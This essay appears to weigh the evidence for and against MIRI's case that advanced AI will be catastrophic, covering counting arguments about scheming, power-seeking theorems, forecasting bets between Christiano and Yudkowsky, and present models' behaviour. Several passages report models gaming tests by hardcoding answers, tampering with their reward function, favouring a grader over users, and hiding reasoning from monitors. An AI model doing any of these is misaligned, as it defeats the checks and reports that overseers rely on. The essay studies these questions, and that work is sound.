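Nobody has been able to state the weighting for a real network. Turner says that repairing the counting argument would require estimating how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming, and that anyone who could do this could probably make fundamental contributions to deep learning theory. According to Turner, Hubinger agrees that researchers do not understand that space well enough. Turner is willing to consider a better version of the argument but regards the matter as settled until someone produces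 one.

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one defender replied that the exact weighting doesn't matter, because the ways of generalising that he wouldn't want vastly outweigh the ones he would under every weighting that seems reasonable. A critic asked why this doesn't also rule out the things deep learning already does. Chatbots follow instructions in other languages even though they were taught to do so with English examples, and nobody derived that from a theory of training either.

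*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* makes the same point with biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, yet it turned out not to be hard for a selection process to produce intelligent animals with legs. The author doesn't know how hard it is to build a selection process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us. He or she grants that counting provides some evidence, which Belrose and Pope deny, but thinks it should count for less the further it is from how developers train these systems. That seems right, because a count can raise the question of what would pick out a friendly AI from all the others, but answering it requires knowledge of training.

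### What the criticism leaves of MIRI's case

Carlsmith isn't at MIRI, and his estimate of 25 per cent is far below MIRI's. Refuting his argument about schemers would damage MIRI's case only if MIRI relies on the same reasoning.

The online supplement to the 2025 book comes close. One page's answer to why an AI would pursue anything except the goal its developers trained it for is "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." In its example, an AI that has learned to paint a barn red might like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and most likely a mix of such things. Nobody knows what it would pursue if it became much smarter. The page describes today's friendly behaviour as a balance between many internal forces, and predicts a new balance once the AI is more intelligent or has more control over its surroundings.

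This argument doesn't require the AI to want reward or to deceive anyone, but it shares a weakness with the argument about schemers. If the existence of many ways to perform well were enough to make training unpredictable, what the learner on the switch panel learns would be unpredictable too. The page needs some reason to think that training favours the wrong ways.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, argues that gradient descent tends to take whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour, just as evolution gave squirrels an instinct to hoard nuts because that was much easier to find than a squirrel that understood winter. It adds that training data don't clearly separate doing what is helpful from doing what makes people say you were helpful. People can investigate this claim about the weighting.

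The switch panel shows why it is a better argument. Suppose the first two switches were in the same position in all eight examples. "The lamp follows the second switch" then fits the examples as well as the true rule, is just as short, and is wrong about every setting the learner hasn't seen. Giving this rule the same weight as the true rule cuts the true rule's chance from 62 per cent to 31. A preference for simplicity can't help the learner choose between them, but one more example, with the two switches in different positions, would rule out the mistaken rule.

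Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right instead. When they moved the coin around in a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to go to the coin. A critic of the book's argument pointed out that a vast number of stranger rules would also have fitted the new examples, but the AI didn't learn any of them.

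Turner's criticism applies where MIRI treats the number of possible motives as evidence in itself, but not to the claim that some particular unwanted motive fits the training as well as the intended one and is no harder to learn. MIRI has plausible examples of such motives, including a drive to flatter users. To argue from these that extinction is nearly certain, MIRI must also show that developers will fail to separate the important unwanted motives from the intended ones in time, and that the unwanted motives that remain will be deadly in a superintelligence.

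Carlsmith has questioned that last step in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an answer to the book. He thinks that if today's AIs already behave well because of a tangle of strange drives, more powerful AIs could plausibly behave as well or better for the same sort of reason. MIRI would reply that a superintelligence will face circumstances unlike any in its training. That may be true, but it's a claim about how different those circumstances will be and how the drives will respond to them.

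Turner also objects to making detailed claims about the internal workings of future AIs on very little evidence. One such claim is that training will produce AIs with goals of their own because such AIs achieve high training scores efficiently. He doubts that this argument provides more than "a single bit of evidence". One bit would only double the odds, while Christiano's estimate and MIRI's differ by a factor of 36.

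### Theorems about seeking power

The theorems that Turner regrets proving are counting arguments too. In a simple version, an AI chooses between being switched off and entering a room from which it can reach any of three end states. If rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned to "off" and the three end states in every possible order, one of the end states gets the highest reward in three quarters of the orders, so most of these AIs would avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021. If one choice leads to options that include a copy of those another choice offers, the first choice is at least as good under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

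In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorem by Turner and his co-authors doesn't support the conclusion people have drawn from it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs would want power strongly enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorem shows only that keeping options open is useful for most goals produced by shuffling rewards among outcomes. Turner and his co-authors only conjectured that such AIs would accumulate resources at others' expense.

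Thorstad also replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large group of linked states that the AI can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has three, the best state is in Dreamland in ten of every thirteen orderings. If the theorem predicts behaviour, developers can make AIs safe by building Dreamland. A defender would probably reply that a sensible AI would see that the ten states are much the same, but then the number of states was never a guide to what the AI would do, and we can learn little from the original result about switching off either. As in Bertrand's paradox, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

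His third objection is that shuffling an AI's values doesn't show how likely training was to produce the shuffled version. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options means that most ways of shuffling his values favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), applies the objection directly to MIRI. It also examines a 2015 model by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, which divides the universe into regions. An AI strips the resources from any region it doesn't care about whenever it can use them elsewhere, and from a region it cares about a little if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Soares and Benson-Tilsen conclude that such an AI would be bad for humans. Thorstad answers that the weight the AI gives the human region is an input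 to the model, and that the AI's human designers would presumably set it. If they make the weight large, the AI will bring resources into that region instead.

Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show the weight will be low, but he is too quick to assume that designers can easily choose it well. In the model's main example, an AI that gives the human region a large weight wants to fill it with as many 1s as possible, which may not suit the people living there. Soares and Benson-Tilsen worried that an AI's preferences would be independent of ours. They assumed this without proving it, and the mathematics doesn't settle whether they or Thorstad are right.

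In the 2026 paper, Thorstad also argues that AIs with a good grasp of morality are less likely to misread instructions disastrously. He asked GPT-4o, a chatbot from 2024, to imagine itself as a superintelligence curing cancer, and it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence against MIRI, which accepts that AIs will understand what people want but doubts that they will care. His more careful main conclusion is that the leading arguments he examines do not establish that AIs will seek catastrophic amounts of power, and that establishing this would require more substantive assumptions about how developers build and train them.

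### Reward hacking since the memo

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. People call this "reward hacking". MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a test in which 80 per cent of attempts involved it, with or without the request "Please do not cheat." Many readers took such behaviour as proof that Turner had been wrong about reward.

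Turner replied in the post on 2025-era reward hacking that "reward hacking" covers two things. An AI may find an unintended way to score well, or it may want the score itself. He said he had denied only that reinforcement learning would make AIs mainly want the score, and that almost all the cheating seen so far involved finding unintended ways to score well. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained its model Claude on a series of tasks that gradually led up to a chance to rewrite its own reward function. Claude rewrote the function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

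Turner also admits a mistake in his 2022 argument that an AI was unlikely to come to value reward because early in training it would not know what reward was. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen any tendency it has to think about getting reward. He now considers true reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. He has published the conditions under which he would be wrong. After ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI would have to reliably prefer getting more reward with the task unfinished to finishing the task without that reward, and it would have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

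A commenter thought the distinction offered limited comfort. Models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with the tests, which is closer to what training rewards than to what people intend. The commenter didn't expect o3 to seize control of its reward signal, but thought reinforcement learning would become unsafe for similar reasons if the trend continued.

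Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, have since found a way to measure something between Turner's two categories. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that the program grading its work rewards one style of code while the company's leaders prefer another, and the second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses the style its grader supposedly rewards in 70 per cent of its answers, and the second uses that same style in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour.

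They applied this to successive versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the models' sensitivity to what users or the company wanted changed comparatively little. The late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In one example, a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, but a stray note mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

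This doesn't meet Turner's conditions. The models gave answers they believed the grader would like and didn't try to alter the reward signal, and the method doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the result weakens any reassurance people might take from his memo, since reinforcement learning made the model care more about its grader without anyone asking for that.

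MIRI can claim some support here, because the book's supplement predicts that training will teach AIs to win approval instead of being helpful. But approval-seeking is an obvious result of such training. The supplement also predicts that a superintelligence will steer towards something "pointless and alien", and a model that tries to please its grader is not much evidence for that.

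## What each side predicted about AI progress and how it turned out

In the autumn of 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky spent several weeks looking for something about AI to bet on. Yudkowsky had been citing AlphaGo as an event that surprised people like Christiano, and Christiano wanted him to either drop the claim or back it with forecasts. Yudkowsky could choose the subject, such as benchmark scores, wages or the price of computing, but he was reluctant, saying, "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days."

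Yudkowsky did commit himself to several claims about the pace of AI in these conversations, and we now have five years of evidence about them. If he had made only that remark, Barnett's complaint would be justified.

### Two pictures of progress

Christiano expects important technologies to improve fairly steadily. The first version is usually poor. As its value becomes clear, more people work on it and use up the easy gains, after which no single idea is likely to produce a huge jump. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who joined the discussion, used aeroplanes to explain how this view differed from Yudkowsky's. In Christiano's view, AI had already had its Wright Flyer, perhaps in AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, and the remaining work was like the decades of work between the Wright brothers and commercial aviation. Yudkowsky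 thought the Flyer was still to come. He expected AGI to happen one day, as human intelligence happened in one species, and thought there might be no sign of it in earlier technology.

Christiano's best-known forecast about AI progress is a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and the world economy normally grows about 3 per cent, so even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary. Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would grow like this. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI short of AGI out of housing and medicine until an AGI could bypass the economy.

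They also discussed what would make each suspect that the other was right. Christiano said he would be worried by an AI industry that stayed small, by systems that looked very clever but added little value, or by big breaks in the relationship between a model's size and its performance. Yudkowsky said that once spending on individual AGI projects passed $50 billion, an outsider could start, weakly, to favour Christiano's picture, and that spending of $10 trillion would favour it by perhaps 20 to one.

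This is a good advance prediction because it includes a number and makes clear which side the evidence would support. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres over four years. Data centres also serve paying customers, so the plan is not a clean measure of spending on one project, but by Yudkowsky's own rule it counts in Christiano's favour.

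### AlphaGo and EfficientZero

The two men disagreed even about how surprising AlphaGo had been. Christiano had a graph from 2014 that showed Go programs improving at a steady rate since 1980, and he first put the AlphaGo programs five or six years ahead of that trend. He then recalculated using Elo ratings, which measure strength from game results. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which meant 16 years of ordinary progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and flaws in the ratings, he settled on ten years ahead of trend, and admitted that this was a lot more than five. He still thought it was weak evidence about AI in general, because so few people had worked on Go that plenty of easy gains were left.

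Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always find a measure, after the fact, on which a surprising development looks gradual. For example, in a later exchange in the comments, one reader offered the rocket that launched Sputnik as a sudden leap in bomb range, and another answered that the rocket's range was only about double that of a wartime bomber.

But Yudkowsky had not predicted AlphaGo's victory either. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given the program a 20 per cent chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and he had not disagreed with them. The win would be evidence for his theory over Christiano's only if his theory had given it a higher probability beforehand, and he could not point to a forecast of his own showing that it had.

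In November Yudkowsky thought he had found a better case. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. He said the result, if real, looked like a straight falsification of Christiano's view of present-day AI. An outside estimate was that the best earlier program would have needed about four times as much practice. Christiano replied that progress on this test had already been roughly fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, and that hardly anyone had been working on it. Such a jump would not have astonished him, and a view that gives an event a 10 per cent chance isn't refuted when the event occurs.

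Yudkowsky reasonably replied that if progress can jump in neglected fields, AGI might come from one. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He said that whatever led to transformative AI would have more work going into it than language models had in 2021, and that a big application won by a clever idea in an uncrowded area would seriously challenge his view. So the argument did produce a testable prediction. Since then, the strongest systems have been language models, which the industry's richest companies compete to build, and no small project has overtaken them. Yudkowsky can say that the decisive step is still ahead, but so far Christiano has been right to expect the major advances to come from crowded fields.

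### Why they found so little to bet on

Yudkowsky's and Christiano's theories gave mostly the same predictions for the next year or two. If a benchmark had shown steady results for two years, Yudkowsky expected a third. He also expected surprises but could not say where. Cotra therefore proposed betting on how many benchmarks in a basket would rise above their trends. Yudkowsky liked the idea in principle but doubted that they could agree on terms. He expected Christiano to look up how often such trends had broken in the past and forecast the same rate, as he would himself.

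This was both a practical difficulty and a concession. If both men would forecast the same number of surprises, Yudkowsky's belief that the world is jumpier than Christiano thinks makes no difference until the end.

Yudkowsky did predict that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it, as it had with Go compared to chess. Christiano was happy to make this a bet. Yudkowsky then worried that someone would collect the data and find the times shrinking, but that Christiano would extrapolate the same trend.

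They differed more over language models. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 lacked some deep core that more layers would not supply, and that a later model would need at least one large innovation to overcome this. Christiano expected bigger networks with modest changes, and perhaps a different training objective, to be enough. He listed some possible innovations and asked which were large, then pointed out that Yudkowsky's answers implied the field was already making more than one large change a year. Since then developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning, and models now reason at length before they answer. The forecasts were too loose to score for either of them, because Yudkowsky could call this the missing innovation and Christiano could call it the new objective he had allowed for.

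Someone who bets that AI will end the world would not be alive to collect the winnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan solved this by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky must repay double, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The bet is a real commitment, but nobody can learn anything from its outcome until then.

### The Olympiad bet

The one clear-cut disagreement was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with six very hard problems, in which about 8 per cent of contestants win gold. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI mastered it in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1 per cent, and at under 4 per cent by the end of 2025. The forecast on the website Metaculus was 8 per cent for roughly the same event, and Yudkowsky doubled it to "at least 16%". Christiano then checked ten past papers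 and found that in some years four correct answers out of six were enough for gold. He said he felt bad about his 4 per cent estimate, and raised it to 8 per cent for gold but kept it at 4 per cent for solving the single hardest problem.

In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold, under the contestants' time limits, at one of the International Math Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano recorded his own probability as under 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as over 16 per cent, and later treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16. The deadline was slightly unclear, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano said he hoped they would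 use the stricter wording.

The ambiguity turned out not to matter. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's system had solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 Olympiad within the time limit, scoring 35 points out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators marked its solutions. A year earlier, DeepMind's programs had reached silver with 28 points, but they had needed two to three days and human experts to translate the questions. OpenAI's model also scored 35, according to three former medallists who marked it for the company. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that traders on prediction markets had thought a gold that year unlikely. On 9 December, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement, so Yudkowsky had won.

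Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2. A person who had trusted the two forecasters equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67 per cent. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano counted a gold as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky and no gold as an eighth of a bit for himself.

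Even a factor of two is probably too large an update. A commenter suggested that 1.05 was closer, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. The bet compared forecasts that each man had spent only a few hours on. Yudkowsky himself thought the outcome unlikely, giving it a 16 per cent chance, and people without MIRI's theory had thought it more likely than he did. One commenter said 30 per cent, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16.

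Christiano wrote beforehand that losing the bet would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to about 40, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 per cent to perhaps 50. Those are large changes in his view of the pace of progress. He also said, before he had a loss to excuse, that the bet had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence or on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because theorem-proving had attracted little investment.

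Luck also contributed to the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. He rated five of the 2025 problems 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000. He rated the sixth 50, or "brutal", and neither company's system solved it. The systems could therefore win gold without solving anything harder than a medium problem. Christiano had warned that one easy exam in four Olympiads might decide the bet. He had been more confident in his prediction about the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky never gave a probability.

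During the original exchange, Christiano also guessed that an AI good enough for gold had only a 20 per cent chance of solving all six problems, and that Yudkowsky would say something like 50. If Yudkowsky had accepted the 50 per cent figure, the missed problem would have favoured Christiano by 0.8 to 0.5 and cancelled most of his loss. He did not accept it, so this prediction can't be scored, but the verdict is weak evidence because one more side bet could nearly have reversed it.

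Christiano's odds of catastrophe and MIRI's differ by a factor of 36. More than five wins of this size would be needed to close that gap, even if each bore directly on whether AI will kill people, and this one did not, because it was about school mathematics.

### The older record

Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts reflect less well on him. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, drew on them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 2001 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky still thought that a small group with the right insights could pull far ahead of everyone else without enormous amounts of hardware. Outside AI, he bet that the Large Hadron Collider would not find the Higgs boson, and lost when physicists announced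 its discovery in 2012.

Some people who replied to Garfinkel objected that Yudkowsky was barely out of his teens when he made the earliest forecasts. That is fair for 2001, but he was 29 by the time of the Hanson debate. Others said that most of his rivals had never made a claim bold enough to be wrong. This is a reason not to rank them above him, but it doesn't make his failed forecasts correct. A fair assessment should also consider, alongside those failures, that he took superhuman AI seriously when very few people did.

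The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is hard to score because they disagreed about several things at once. Hanson expected AI to need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many separate improvements, shared among many firms. Yudkowsky expected a few general methods to produce most of the progress, and one project to race ahead. A few general methods have gone remarkably far, as Yudkowsky predicted. But they needed enormous computing power, and several companies have stayed close to one another, which fits Hanson's view. The close competition matters more for MIRI's forecast, because the prospect of one project suddenly taking the lead made the early version so frightening.

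Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how accurate the roboticist Hans Moravec had been. In a 1988 book, Moravec predicted that $10 million supercomputers would have enough computing power for a humanlike mind before 2010, and that $1,000 personal computers would match them by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered this as a failed forecast of human-level AI around 2010. Christiano read the book as forecasting it for about 2030, which would make Moravec one of the most accurate people of his time. Moravec published his predictions in advance, but he didn't say clearly which date was his forecast for human-level AI, so both readings were possible.

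### The 2026 re-evaluation

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It goes through Yudkowsky's 43 points one by one and still agrees with most of them, but it concludes that the past four years of progress fit Christiano's views better. In 2022 Christiano had described AIs that would be trained on many short tasks, become useful first as collaborators in knowledge work, and gradually get better at longer jobs. The paper considers this a good account of how developers train and use AI in 2026, and finds it striking that Christiano wrote it when GPT-3 was the state of the art.

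Yudkowsky often compares AI to a rocket, saying that you can know where it will land without knowing its path. One reply was that some people who disagree with him about the outcome had predicted the path of AI progress fairly well, so they may understand AI better than he does.

In the comments, Kokotajlo objected to the post's original claim that Yudkowsky was "surrounded by" people who predicted the trajectory. He thought it was basically just Christiano, that the gap between the two was not huge, and that Christiano had also made mistakes, including the Olympiad bet. Another commenter, who had agreed with Christiano's predictions at the time, replied that several others had too, and that deferring to MIRI's writing would have made the commenter's own predictions bad. Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that it was basically just Christiano, but maintained that nobody had predicted the path "pretty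 precisely", though Christiano had come closer than Yudkowsky. The author reworded the "surrounded by" sentence.

A forecaster who shares many of MIRI's fears and a critic of MIRI ended up agreeing about who was ahead but not by how much, and they have no way to measure it. Christiano wrote his text in 2022, before the events, so it is much better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. But he attached few probabilities to it, and a sympathetic reader decided four years later which passages had come true. The Olympiad forecast is much narrower, but it is better evidence per word because both men had said what would count as losing.

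Yudkowsky used the example of red and blue cars to argue that the methods an AI finds for problems we want solved will readily carry over to problems we don't. The author called this wrong in the way that matters, because companies spend billions training particular skills and those skills improve much faster than the rest. A critic replied that each new generation of models gets better at nearly everything, so a good programmer also becomes a good lawyer. Both observations can be true, because a new generation can improve at nearly everything and still be strongest in the skills it was trained for. The participants thought that laboratories probably had figures on how much training in one skill improves others, but nobody in the discussion could produce them.

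The author also argued that the sharp gain in capabilities Yudkowsky expects had not arrived by April 2026, although companies were already using AI heavily in AI research. One commenter replied that this was unsurprising because people still had to supervise the models closely and the models could not yet judge their own work over long periods. The reply is reasonable, but it would be stronger if MIRI had said in 2022 how much AI-run research without such a gain would count against the theory.

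At least one of Yudkowsky's forecasts has a deadline. In September 2022 he opened a market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would understand any useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. A commenter recalled that Yudkowsky's bets had lowered the market's probability to 25 per cent. A "no" would be ambiguous, because it could mean either that researchers had failed to see inside the models or that they had looked and found only familiar ideas.

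### Smooth, but faster than expected

Kokotajlo also wrote in his comment that Christiano had told him a few days earlier that he now considered a slow takeoff, with the four-year doubling first, only 40 per cent likely. This report is second-hand, but Christiano had said the Olympiad would move his view in that direction.

This does not mean that Christiano has adopted Yudkowsky's picture, because his definition of a fast takeoff is about world output. If AI improves along a perfectly smooth curve but businesses are slow to use it, output may not double in four years before AI research is automated, and the takeoff will count as fast. In 2021 Cotra asked both men how long the final rise from subhuman to superhuman AI might take, on a range from two hours to two years. Christiano ruled out two hours and thought two years likely, because an AI that could make that rise in hours would come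 years after one that needed much longer. Yudkowsky was open to the whole range, so a two-year takeoff would be consistent with both views.

People disagree about whether MIRI ever predicted the two-hour version. One commenter on the 2026 post had understood around 2018 that MIRI was forecasting an AI that would improve itself within days or months, before anything remotely comparable existed. People now said that this was only a scenario the theory had not ruled out. Another commenter pointed to a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky that leaves the speed open and stresses being ready for the fastest case. If that was always his view, slow progress does not refute it, but he also gets no credit for predicting the speed.

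Measurements since then suggest that progress has been steady and very fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Christiano's expectation that ability would grow along a measurable trend looks good, but the 25 per cent chance he gave in early 2022 of transformative AI by 2040 looks too low.

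He was one of many who underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 per cent by September. Those who came close included the leaders of the companies building the systems that MIRI wants to stop, who slightly overestimated progress. So a person could have predicted the pace about right without any of MIRI's beliefs about alien goals.

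The speed of AI progress still has some effect on the danger. Christiano hopes researchers will learn from each generation of AI before the next one arrives, and they can learn less if the generations come faster. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent in a slow takeoff and 40 per cent in a fast one. If they think a slow takeoff is 70 per cent likely, their overall risk is 22.5 per cent. If they lower the chance of a slow takeoff to 40 per cent, as Christiano reportedly has, their overall risk rises to 30 per cent, which is a serious increase but still far below 90. To reach 90, they would have to change the 15 and 40 per cent estimates, and they can't work out new values for those from forecasts about benchmarks or growth rates.

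Smooth progress does not show that the danger will grow smoothly. A commenter on the 2026 post compared the risk to a quantity that stays at zero until ability crosses some threshold, then climbs. An AI that started 50 units below the threshold and gained one unit a month would look harmless for four years, and its developers' safety methods would seem to be working the whole time. Christiano could be right about progress in each of those months without having shown that there is no threshold, though Yudkowsky has not said where it is.

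## Whether the behaviour of present AI systems counts for or against MIRI

Millions of people use present AI models every day and researchers have tested them for years, so their behaviour offers some evidence about what goals future systems will have. Forecasts about the speed of AI progress don't answer that question. MIRI and its critics both think the evidence from present models supports their own view.

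### Understanding and caring

In an old essay, Yudkowsky imagines a genie that takes wishes literally. Your mother is in a burning building, and you wish for her to be further from its centre. The genie throws her out of the building. You also wanted her alive and unburned, but a list of everything you wanted would be very long.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, rarely made this kind of mistake with ordinary requests. Barnett (2023) concluded in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it did before.

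Barnett's argument depends on a distinction, which many readers missed, between an AI that understands human values and one that reliably reports them. An AI could accurately predict what people would approve of and still lie about it or stay silent. Developers would find it more useful to have a function that reliably rates how good any outcome they describe is. Barnett calls producing such a function "value identification", and he thought GPT-4 was on the way to doing it about as well as an ordinary person. He did not claim that GPT-4 wants good outcomes or that alignment is easy.

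Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. He had used the genie to argue that getting anything at all into an AI's preferences is difficult and unreliable, and that it becomes more dangerous when the thing is as complicated as human wishes.

MIRI's old texts partly support him. Its 2017 technical agenda warns that a system clever enough to work out what its operators intend must also be built to pursue those intentions. So MIRI distinguished between understanding intentions and caring about them before GPT-4 appeared.

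But MIRI also treated specifying the goal as a serious problem. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. He said most of the critical work was in designing a process that learns the right objective and in making sure the AI then pursues it. Barnett is right that MIRI thought both tasks were hard.

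How far MIRI should have changed its mind depends on how hard it had thought each part was. If it had put the chance of solving each part in time at 20 per cent, the chance of solving both was 4 per cent, and solving the first would raise it to 20 per cent. If it had put the chances at 90 per cent for the first part and 4.4 per cent for the second, the chance of solving both was again about 4 per cent, but solving the first would raise it only to 4.4 per cent. The old texts that Barnett quotes contain no such figures, so he can show that MIRI should have become more hopeful but not by how much.

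Barnett expected some people to answer that judgment as good as a human's was never enough. He thought this unreasonable, since *AGI Ruin* asks only for an AI that doesn't kill everyone. But even a low standard can be hard to meet when a powerful AI searches for outcomes that the function rates highly. If a judge wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000, someone who submits a single plan runs little risk. But an AI that sorts through a million plans, of which ten are good, will find about 100 bad ones that the judge approves. If it picks at random from the approved plans, it will choose a bad one about ten times out of eleven.

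One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had predicted AI would reach GPT-4's command of language before it could match humans in general science. MIRI's defenders still argued that this was good news for alignment only if someone could say how to use it. They said that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good would also be short, but that nobody thinks it would help.

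A critic replied by suggesting a use, which was for developers to make an AI think out loud in ordinary text that people could read. OpenAI later relied heavily on this idea. *An Alien Mind*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls it the company's primary bet for checking how its models behave outside the situations they trained on. OpenAI rewards the results of the written reasoning and tries not to grade the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it.

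By September 2026, however, Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers often have to grade. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do much more without writing any of it down. So AI's early command of language gave developers a useful safety tool, as the critic expected, but it is weakening as the models become more powerful.

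Another commenter asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted people's preferences and did not share them. Unless something observable would differ between the two cases, the claim that GPT-4 doesn't care about those preferences is as hard to test as anything else in this dispute. A reader sympathetic to MIRI replied that current models do care about our preferences, and that the problem was making powerful ones care robustly. This reader proposed a proper test, saying they would become more hopeful if developers could, without adding separate filters, make models that nobody could "jailbreak", or trick into dropping their restrictions. According to *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, no company had managed to prevent jailbreaking by 2025.

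### The Mechanize essay

In November 2025 Barnett returned to the subject with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. They would have a lot to lose if governments followed MIRI's advice, which is a reason to check their claims carefully, though readers can do that without trusting them.

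Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers stories in place of evidence. In its main chapter on misalignment, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two imaginary aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but found effectively no research on real models. They don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about earlier systems.

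They also consider the book's theory weak. Like Pope, they point to how little the genome can specify, and prefer to compare training with a person's upbringing. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely condemn it too. S.K., a LessWrong commenter replying to the essay, objected that this fails for extramarital sex. The objection has some force, because upbringing shapes what people call wrong more reliably than what they do.

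Their harshest charge is that MIRI's method is closer to theology than to science. They say that even belief in a flat Earth starts from observations, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about idealised beings that don't exist, explain their concepts through parables, and conclude that humanity must either achieve alignment or die out. S.K. thought the metaphors were an unfortunate quirk that makes the arguments look worse than they are, and summarised the book's main argument in a few sentences. Because the argument can be summarised without the parables, readers can dispute its premises whatever they think of the parables.

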